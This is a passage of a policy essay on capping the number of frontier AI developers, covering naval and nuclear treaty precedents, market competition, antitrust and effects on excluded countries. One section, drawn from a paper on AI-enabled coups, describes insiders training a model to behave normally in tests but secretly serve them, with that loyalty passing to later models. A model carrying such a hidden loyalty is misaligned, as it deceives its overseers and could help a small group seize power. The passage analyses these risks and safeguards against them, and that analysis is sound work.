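The treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so navies competed in those classes instead. All five countries began building cruisers close to the maximum size. In 1930 America, Britain and Japan agreed to limit these classes too. An AI cap would give developers a similar reason to train many models just below its threshold, or to spend more computing power on running the models they already have.

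Many Japanese naval officers resented a ratio that marked their country as inferior. As Japan's ambitions in Asia grew, its government demanded equality, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty would have allowed. The fixed ratio had suited Japan when it feared an expensive race, but its leaders came to think they could do better alone. Fixed national quotas for AI would be under similar pressure if China overtook the United States.

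### The Baruch Plan

The proposals for a single international AI laboratory have a close precedent from early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how to prevent an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the resulting plan and why it failed.

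The experts thought inspections alone would be insufficient. They proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the material for bombs and have a monopoly on work with military uses. Countries could run their own power stations on fuel that the Authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. (Experts then believed that such treatment was possible, but it isn't.)

The Authority would distribute its plants among several countries. If the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have all of them. MAGIC would lack this protection if it had only one site, because the host government could seize everything.

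Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, that no country could veto. He gave mining and refining back to private industry. He also insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first and that America give up its bombs only at the end.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only America had at the time, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice was a veto.

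The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiations to a card game in which Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before America decided whether to go on playing. The cards were American ignorance of Soviet atomic research and of Soviet uranium supplies. An AI agreement that began with a full declaration of chips and models could put the country with fewer of them in a similar position.

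Inspections were another problem, because any system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Inspectors in an AI data centre could also learn secrets that would help a rival copy or sabotage a project, so researchers want verification devices that reveal as little as possible.

Neither government wanted the plan enough to accept its drawbacks. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials valued their country's monopoly on the bomb and expected to keep it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was to America's as an oxcart is to a car. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

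Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. They suggest that an agreement would have been easier if the two sides had been roughly equal in military power, because they could then have made equal concessions. America and China are closer to equality in AI than America and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946. But the earlier negotiators would not give up control even though they had just lived through a world war and seen atomic bombs destroy two cities.

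### What frontier AI lacks

Nuclear limits have been helped by the diminishing value of additional weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country that could survive an attack and retaliate gains little from adding to its arsenal, but that nobody has identified a similar point of diminishing returns for AI. A permitted developer would therefore keep wanting better models, and an excluded one would have a growing reason to break the rules.

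Inspectors can also distinguish civilian from military nuclear work to some extent. Power stations normally use uranium enriched far below the about 90 per cent needed for weapons, so Iran's stock at 60 per cent stands out. A frontier AI model has no comparable marker, because the same weights can help a bank repair its software or help a criminal attack it.

| Feature that helped | Where it helped | Does frontier AI have it? |
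|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and known smallpox virus survived only in laboratories | Partly. Few companies make advanced chips, but many organisations own them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed |
| Visible sites | Foreign observers could watch shipyards, and nuclear tests and large plants are hard to hide | For the largest training runs. Small clusters that run finished models are easy to hide |
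| Low commercial value | Laboratories earned nothing from smallpox virus, and countries could have nuclear power without bombs | No. Companies earn billions of dollars from their most capable models |
| Slow copying | Each battleship took years to build, and each bomb needs its own nuclear material | No. Training is slow, but anyone with the weights can copy them in hours |

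## What would a cap do to competition between companies?

If the number of frontier AI models were capped, the right to have one could be worth billions of dollars a year, and customers would pay for much of that through higher prices. The size of the price increase would depend on how many companies would develop frontier models without a cap.

### How many developers the market can support

A developer pays to train a model before the model has any customers, and the cost is the same whether it serves a thousand people or a billion. Answering one more question costs very little by comparison. A company with more customers can therefore spread the cost of training across more of them, which favours a few large companies. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examined this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They saw fierce competition among the leading developers,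 but thought economies of scale might concentrate the industry later. They worried that one company might come to dominate the market, and that a single company might control several stages of the business, such as the computers, the models and the applications.

A standard economic model, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, gives a rough idea of how the training bill limits the number of companies. Suppose n identical companies sell the same product, and each chooses how much to sell given what the others are selling. Let G be the gap between the cost of serving one more customer (the running cost) and the highest price any customer would pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, then:

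price − running cost = G/(n + 1)

each company's yearly profit before training = 4M/(n + 1)²

M is what a monopolist would earn before paying for training. New companies enter the market until the next one could not cover its training costs. The table assumes, for illustration, that M is $100 billion a year.

| Companies | Price above running cost, as a share of G | Profit each, before training | After $1 billion of training | After $10 billion of training |
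|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $100 billion | $99 billion | $90 billion |
| 3 | 25% | $25 billion | $24 billion | $15 billion |
| 5 | 17% | $11.1 billion | $10.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10 | 9% | $3.3 billion | $2.3 billion | −$6.7 billion |
| 19 | 5% | $1 billion | 0 | −$9 billion |

If training costs $10 billion a year, only five companies can make a profit, so a cap of ten changes nothing. If it costs $1 billion, 19 companies can make a profit, and a cap of ten nearly doubles the margin that customers pay above running cost. This model is crude, because prices also depend on how companies compete. Even two companies can push prices close to running cost if they compete directly on price, and ten can charge almost as much as a monopolist if they quietly match one another's prices.

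The market for frontier models already looks concentrated. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant sellers of access to models, a business worth more than $37 billion in 2025, in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier. Belfield expected that governments would need to deal with only five to ten very large companies.

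In the economic model, only five companies compete when training costs $10 billion, so a cap of ten has no effect. If a cheaper training method cut the cost to $1 billion, the number of companies would rise to 19 without a cap but stop at ten with one. A newcomer can overcome high costs with a better method or a patient investor, but it can't get onto a full list of permitted developers by building a better model.

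American aviation had a barrier of this kind. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major national airline) in 40 years. Mergers reduced the original sixteen to about ten. Flights within California and Texas were outside the board's control, and fares there were often about half those on similar routes between states. The board also set fares, so its refusal to admit new airlines does not explain the whole difference. A cap on AI developers carries a similar risk of consolidation, because a limit of ten companies would not stop them from merging into six.

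### The value of a place

With ten companies and a training cost of $1 billion, each company in the model makes $2.3 billion a year more than it needs to stay in business. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a permanent right to that income is worth about $23 billion. In an auction, bidders might pay nearly that much. The winners would then earn only an ordinary return and would lose heavily if the government later added places, so they would fight any expansion. New York's taxi medallions worked this way. The city limited their number, and the price passed $1 million before ride-hailing apps cut it to a fraction of that. Many drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion could not repay the loan.

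A valuable place under the cap could make its holder more careful. If a precaution lowers the chance of losing a $23 billion place by 2 percentage points, it is worth up to $460 million to the developer. The economist Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks with more market power, and so more to lose from failure, took fewer risks. But the threat of losing a place works only if the developer believes the government would carry it out, which is doubtful when hospitals and ministries depend on the company.

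Competition also gives companies a reason to be careful, because customers can leave. Sacks argues that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. A cap would leave liability in place but give unhappy customers fewer alternatives.

The effect on research is harder to predict. Permitted developers could use their extra profits to try unusual methods, or they could all pursue the same one. An established company also gains less than a newcomer from a better design, because the design replaces its own product. If its current model earns $3 billion a year and a new design would earn $4 billion, the company gains $1 billion by switching, while a newcomer with the same design would gain the full $4 billion. Under a cap, that newcomer would have to sell its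 idea to a permitted developer. Ten permitted developers might bid against one another, but a single international laboratory could set the price. Some supporters of a cap would welcome slower progress in capabilities, but an outsider with a safer way to build frontier models would face the same obstacle.

### What rivalry has done to prices

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, or more than 280-fold. Epoch AI compared several tests and levels of performance in March 2025 and found that prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50.

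Competition clearly caused some of the fall in prices. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two models free within hours. Their costs can't have dropped that much overnight. Open-weight models add to the pressure because any company with suitable chips can sell access to them, so sellers compete to run the same model at the lowest cost. In the British government's simulated network attack, the open models cost much less to run than the closed ones, though they completed less of the attack.

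Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the leading models are so similar that they are basically commodities, and that they are hard to profit from because free rivals are only a few months behind. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* makes the same point about cheaper Chinese models.

But chips and algorithms also improved over these years, and developers learned to get the same performance from much smaller models. A monopolist would have passed on part of those savings. In the economic model above, a single seller whose running cost falls by $1 lowers its price by 50 cents, while ten competing sellers lower theirs by 91 cents. Some prices may also be below cost. The Townhall column says that OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026, so its investors may be paying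 for part of what its customers use.

The figures may overstate the savings, too. A small model that has trained on questions like those in the test can match an older model's score without being as useful. Newer models also often produce many more tokens per task, so the price of a task falls more slowly than the price of a token.

A cap would not reverse past falls in price, because copies of older open-weight models would remain available. Prices would be most likely to rise for the newest capabilities, which only permitted developers could sell.

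### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. The resulting rules can be too weak, or strict in ways that keep competitors out.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has given the best-known account of officials planning to limit the number of AI companies. In interviews after the 2024 election, he said that he and his business partner had met senior Biden administration staff in Washington that May. According to Andreessen, the staff told them not to fund AI start-ups, because the government intended to let two or three large companies run the industry under its control and to protect them from competition. He said the meetings helped persuade him to support Donald Trump.

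The administration's published policies, however, favored competition. Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, told agencies to promote competition and help small developers. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open-weight models at that stage, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was then investigating the big technology companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. These documents don't show what somebody said in a private meeting. An official who predicted that costs would leave only two or three companies could have sounded like one who wanted that result. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had reason to be alarmed whether the official was predicting that result or wanted it.

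Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks told him and Sam Altman to go ahead without waiting for anyone's permission, and to stop pretending they needed to form a cartel. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

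He repeated the charge after Amodei outlined legislation on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from early December, quotes him as saying that the proposed assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thought these checks would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. But Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that in July he saw merit in one form of oversight, Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body.

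That plan could lead to rules that are too weak. It is modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, which depends on the firms it supervises for its money. Kahn describes a consulting firm's analysis, which found that FINRA had not labeled a single brokerage "restricted" in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. If ten permitted developers paid for their own regulator, losing any one of them would greatly reduce its budget.

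Supporters of regulation reply that rules can be limited to the largest developers. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. The plans that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published in mid-2026 covered only the most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, argues that licensing doesn't have to produce regulatory capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

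Simple arithmetic supports this reply. If tests and audits cost $20 million, they would double the cost of a $20 million model but add only 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion one. A threshold between those two model costs removes most of the unfairness that Sacks describes. A small company pays nothing until it crosses the threshold, and then it can pay for the tests and carry on.

The reply works well for a licence but poorly for a number cap, under which the same exemption would help a small company only while it stayed small. Once the company reached the threshold, all ten places would already be taken, even if it was willing to pay for tests. Investors often back a start-up because it might become one of the largest companies, so the cap could also make it harder for the company to raise money long before it reached the frontier.

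The laboratory leaders' plans set no fixed number, and OpenAI says it wants a competitive industry in which many companies can succeed, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that the leading developers are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Because a company can sincerely fear a danger and also profit from the rule against it, it is better to judge the rule by its likely effects than by its supporters' motives.

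### Agreements between rivals

Ten developers who agreed among themselves to keep out an eleventh would risk violating Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they hear no justification for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a classic example.

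In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies these rules to a plan under which developers would pause work when a model failed a safety test. A company that paused by itself would run little legal risk, because it would have made no agreement. If each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal pact would carry the most legal risk, because it would need firm commitments, inspections and penalties to work, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove an unlawful agreement.

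Such a pact might be illegal even if its purpose were safety. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A pact to cap the number of developers would probably be even harder to defend than a pause, since it would exclude newcomers even if their models had not failed any test.

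Developers already face a lawsuit over something much less restrictive than a cap. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public statements about pacing the frontier amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

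A law would change this because, as Felstead explains, companies that obey a binding statute are not conspiring with one another. Informal encouragement from officials gives much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. The companies argued that officials had known about the scheme and approved of it, but the court rejected this defence because Congress had not authorised the scheme. Companies may still lobby together for a law that would hurt their rivals, as the court ruled in a 1961 case about railways and truckers. Ten developers could therefore campaign openly for a cap that they could not lawfully agree to themselves. If a government adopted the cap, that would remove the antitrust problem, but people could still suspect that the developers had swayed the government for their own benefit.

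The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption to cover a slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* records similar doubts from Biden officials. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, thought existing laws were sufficient, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

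Congress has a narrower bill before it, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. According to PRIA, a website that summarises legislation, the bill would let companies share information about security risks and agree to delay or limit releases. They would have to tell the Justice Department about the specific risk before any joint delay, and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only for security. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) says the bans on price-fixing and monopolisation would remain. Companies would struggle to meet these terms with a permanent limit on the number of developers.

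The antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) mostly opposed a formal antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that hurt competition. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and say whether it would sue, and its antitrust chief has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. By early December, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

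### Remedies for market power

If governments imposed a cap, they could try to limit what the permitted developers charged or whom they refused to serve. Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a duty to serve customers on equal terms, like those governments once placed on railways, telegraphs and telephones. Under this duty, sellers of AI models could not cut off a customer or slow its service because it competed with them, or use its data to copy its product.

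Windsurf makes software that helps people write code. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off its access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Windsurf could turn to other models. Under a cap, though, all the remaining developers might also sell coding software, and a company in Windsurf's position could then have only rivals to buy from.

A developer could charge every company the same price for access and still undercut its competitors. Suppose it charges every coding company $10 for access that costs $2 to provide, and sells its own coding tool for $11. A rival that spends $2 on its own software needs $12 to break even. If the developer also spends $2 on software, its tool costs only $4, because it pays the $10 access fee to itself. Regulators would have to monitor the gap between the access price and the tool's price, as well as check that everyone paid the same. A duty to offer equal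 terms would also need exceptions for dangerous customers and for companies that wanted to distil the model, and a developer could misuse those exceptions to turn away a competitor.

Price regulation would limit high prices directly. The usual method lets a company charge enough to recover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment. Economists have known since the 1960s that this can encourage too much investment, because a company earns more by owning more equipment. An AI developer's equipment would be chips and data centres, which many supporters of a cap would rather limit.

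A regulator could instead set a maximum price that falls each year, but this would be hard because AI costs change so quickly. Suppose a service costs $8 to provide and sells for $10, and the regulator expects costs to halve, so it halves the price to $5. If costs actually fall by 90 per cent, to 80 cents, the developer's margin rises from $2 to $4.20. If they fall by only 20 per cent, to $6.40, the developer loses money on every sale and may stop offering the service. The regulator would also have to decide what to price, since a million tokens from one model may do far more work than a million from another.

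Under a cap, public ownership would send the profits from holding one of the few places to taxpayers. Schneier and Sanders suggest turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public bodies if they fail financially. Under their proposal, national laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run them under strict rules on fees. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. Public owners could charge only what the service cost, though they would have less reason to cut that cost than a company with rivals.

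A cap would make Schneier and Sanders's plan more expensive. They expect the government to take over companies that investors have abandoned, but a company with one of ten legal places would be much less likely to fail. To buy it at the market price, the government would have to pay for the value its own cap had created. It would do better to decide who should own the places before handing them out.

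Safety officials might not be the right people to supervise competition under a cap. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency that would both enforce safety testing and encourage competition. They reason that AI companies rely on cloud computing, app stores and other markets that the government has never properly regulated. Under a cap, that agency would have to promote competition among ten companies while keeping all others out.

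## What would a cap mean for political power and the countries left out?

A regulator that decides who may build frontier AI is part of a government that also wants to use the models. In Schmidt's scenario, governments would own the models. He did not say who would control them, but for a model kept on a military base it would presumably be whoever commands the armed forces. In the United States that is the president, and in China it is the Communist Party's leaders. If the permitted developers stayed private, their chief executives would have day-to-day control, subject to any conditions the government attached to a place under the cap.

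### How a small group could seize power

People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, or at least stand aside. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building, but many of them moved slowly, and legislators voted the decree down within hours. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to win such people over.

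A leader might order the armed forces to use an AI workforce that openly obeyed him whatever the law said. A few insiders at a developer might also secretly train a model to behave normally in tests but serve them when it mattered, and the army might then install it without knowing about its loyalty to them. Developers increasingly use existing models to build new ones, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about a group that has sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Most of this lies in the future, since today's models could not staff an army.

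A cap would make secret loyalties and sole access more likely. Forethought makes this argument about merging the West's AI projects into one. A lone project has no competitors forcing it to sell its best systems, so it can keep them to itself. There are also fewer outside experts with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Suppose each rival developer has a 20 per cent chance of noticing a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model. The chance that at least one notices is 87 per cent with nine rivals and 36 per cent with two. But even nine rivals would notice little if the model never left a guarded base.

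Forethought also points out that there is only one president, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely the government's leaders can work with each one, and the less independent each becomes.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and want governments to put the same ban in law and in their AI contracts. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and tight internal security would stop company insiders from tampering with a model's training. Developers would tell outsiders what their best systems can do and how people use them. Several independent bodies would have access to equally capable AI, so that no one group had a monopoly on it.

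A government could combine all these safeguards with a cap. Forethought worries that a powerful project could later ignore or drop such rules, whereas a company can't simply get rid of its competitors.

In 2026, AI developers risked losing US government business if they restricted how the government used their models. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that label from the department, and the two were still in a legal battle in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

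Anthropic could at least refuse the government and go to court. Under a cap, the government could threaten to take away a company's place among the permitted developers as well as its contracts, and a nationalised developer would have no independent owner who could refuse. But competition also gives a company that refuses only limited protection, because the government can take its business to a more compliant rival.

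### Ten minds

A few models could have enormous influence even if nobody plotted a coup. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that he expected economies of scale to leave one to five companies. Each would have one to three leading AIs running in a million copies, for a total of one to fifteen distinct systems, which he rounded to "basically 10 minds". If they were superintelligent, he said, their values would determine what armies of robots did and what people read on their phones.

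Some members of a large civil service will object to a bad order because each person has their own conscience, whereas copies of one AI model are likely to share the same values and make the same mistakes.

Kokotajlo thinks nobody currently chooses the values of the leading AIs, because developers don't know how to specify them reliably. If they learned how, between one and a hundred people might make the choice, starting with the companies' chief executives, and he finds this terrifying too. He would like AI to develop gradually across millions of small clusters of chips, but thinks this would require early international coordination. He says a more realistic hope is a world that still has only a few leading AIs, but where everyone can vote on their values. People might vote for rights for all humans and a share of the profits for each.

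Kokotajlo expects about ten systems without a cap, so his concern isn't a direct argument against one. A cap would make the concentration harder to undo, but the treaty creating the cap could also provide for the vote he wants. Schmidt's version would make such a vote difficult because eight of the ten models would belong to two countries with about a fifth of the world's people, and one of those countries doesn't hold free elections.

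### Whether a few projects are easier to oversee

Supporters of a cap can reply that legislatures and courts could supervise ten known projects much more easily than a thousand hidden ones. A committee with 40 qualified investigators could post four at each of ten developers, but it could visit each of a thousand developers only occasionally. To stop an abuse, a judge needs to know whom to name in an order and which site to search. Hidden projects could also help a conspiracy, because no auditor would be examining their models for secret loyalties.

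The argument assumes that the overseers can get access. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an investigation into wartime spending, asked about a huge secret plant in Washington State. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him not to investigate it, and Truman agreed. The plant was meant to make plutonium for the atomic bomb, and Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945. Schmidt's data centres would be similarly secret. The American and Chinese presidents would know where each other's models were, but their own legislators might know very little about what the models were doing.

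The US executive branch already has some privileged knowledge of new models. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 order that set up a classified process for deciding which frontier models the order covers, and a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Treasury and two security agencies are in charge. A cap would improve oversight only if legislators and judges had their own right to inspect the permitted developers, and staff who could understand what they saw.

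### Depending on the same few models

A cap would also mean that more people relied on each model. Suppose each model breaks down on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others, and all have equal numbers of users. On an average day 1 per cent of users lose service, however many models there are, but most users lose service together more often when there are fewer models. With one model, this happens on one day in a hundred. With three, two must fail at once, which happens about once in nine years. With ten, six must fail at once, which practically never happens.

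Ten models would be plenty if they failed independently and people could switch between them. But developers share methods and cloud suppliers, so several models could fail together. And a hospital in a country whose government trusts only one foreign supplier would depend on a single model, even if nine others existed.

A breakdown is obvious, but a widely used model can also make errors that nobody notices. If most banks use the same model to judge loan applications, a person it wrongly rejects has few other banks to try. If most programmers use the same model, it may put the same security flaw into thousands of products.

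A government can also cause an outage. On 13 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users after the US government banned foreigners from using them, and Fable 5 did not return to the public until 1 July. Customers could use other companies' models during those 18 days. Under a cap, they would have fewer alternatives, and the same government might control all of them.

### Dependency or weakness

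Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI risks the supplier copying sensitive data, raising prices, holding back the best capabilities or cutting off service. The supplier's decisions about what a model should say also affect every application built on it. Businesses can change suppliers, but citizens can't when their tax office or health service runs on foreign AI. A country that avoids foreign AI escapes these problems but may fall behind in productivity, science and defence.

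Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI gives the same American and Chinese shares for the 500 largest AI supercomputers. These shares could be quite inaccurate because the underlying data are incomplete. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025 is higher than the memo's October figure for the whole United States. Even allowing for such errors, Schmidt's invented allocation would give China and the rest of the world a larger share of the places than they have of computing capacity.

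The memo compares four ways in which such a country could obtain advanced AI, and a cap would affect all of them.

| Option | Main drawback, according to Abecassis and colleagues | What a cap would change |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | The supplier can restrict or end the service | There would be fewer suppliers |
| Use open-weight models | They trail the frontier, and governments may stop their release | A treaty might forbid permitted developers to publish weights |
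| Support a national company | It is expensive for one country and usually stays behind the frontier | The company could not build frontier models without a place |
| Join a multinational project | It would need much more investment to keep up with the frontier | The project could not build frontier models without a place |

The authors favour the multinational project, so they have some reason to stress the drawbacks of the alternatives. They still accept that open-weight models may be good enough for many commercial purposes. A cap that also restricted open-weight releases would remove the cheapest way to avoid dependency.

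### What excluded countries could demand

The nuclear treaty offered help with peaceful technology to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, and countries without a place under an AI cap would want something comparable. At a minimum, they would ask for guaranteed access to the permitted models, at a fair price and without long delays. They could also ask for a vote on the rules, including when to admit new developers. Several of them together could demand one of the places under the cap for a joint project. Because the permitted models might be able to attack their banks and power grids, they could also seek security assurances, promises that no holder of a permitted model would use AI against them and that the holders would help if somebody else did.

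Some countries would have leverage over the permitted developers because they control part of the chip supply chain. The Dutch government could stop ASML from selling the lithography machines that advanced chip makers need. Taiwan could restrict TSMC's exports, though it depends on American protection and would hesitate to quarrel with Washington. Most countries control nothing as important to the developers.

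### Why promises of access may not be believed

The European Union learned in June 2026 how quickly it could lose access to a frontier model. Anthropic had initially offered Mythos only to selected companies and agencies, so they could fix flaws in their own software. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain that only Americans were taking part at first. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation.

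Days later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. The controls covered everywhere outside the United States and every foreigner inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June it announced that the government would let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls.

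Anthropic had made the offer, but the American government could cancel it, so the EU would have needed a promise from both. Even a government's promise may not be enough. Promising access is easy when nothing is wrong, but a country would be most tempted to break the promise in an emergency, which is also when others would need the model most. It could also supply a weaker version without telling them.

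Security assurances have the same problem. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain assured it that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

An excluded country could be sure of access to a frontier model only if it had the weights, and enough chips to run them, on its own territory. But that would give thieves another copy to steal, and supporters of a cap want as few copies as possible. Excluded countries could instead try to deter others from cutting off their access. For example, the Netherlands could reserve the right to stop supplying chip-making machines to any country that broke a promise to provide access.

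Distrust can also last much longer than an embargo. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. The Obama administration published more about its surveillance and added safeguards, but Kerry says the distrust endured. The EU's highest court has since twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to America. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, as saying the government had shown its "willingness to arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use".

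### What governments said in 2026

The leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, a few days after the export controls began. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. According to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), several countries raised wider access with Lutnick at the opening dinner, and the partners could be countries or companies. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, says Lutnick himself pitched the idea, and warns that it would make access to American AI a privilege.

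Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron of France was glad that American officials recognised the models' dangers, but called the ban "strictly nationalist". European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, according to The National (2026).

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amodei proposed cooperation, excluding China, on "structured access" to frontier models and on trade in chips. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that America could lead on standards. Such a coalition would decide who may use the best models without limiting who may build them. The heads of Mistral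 and Cohere, the companies most likely to claim Schmidt's two remaining places, also attended the lunch.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states represented. Tanner and colleagues report that the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global system of governance and for "locked-in access" for developing countries. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN's scientific panel argued that the divide between countries depends on their ability to influence AI's development as well as their access to it. A permanent cap would deny most countries that ability. But capacity-building rarely extends to training frontier models, so many countries would lose little at first if a cap applied only to the largest training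 runs.

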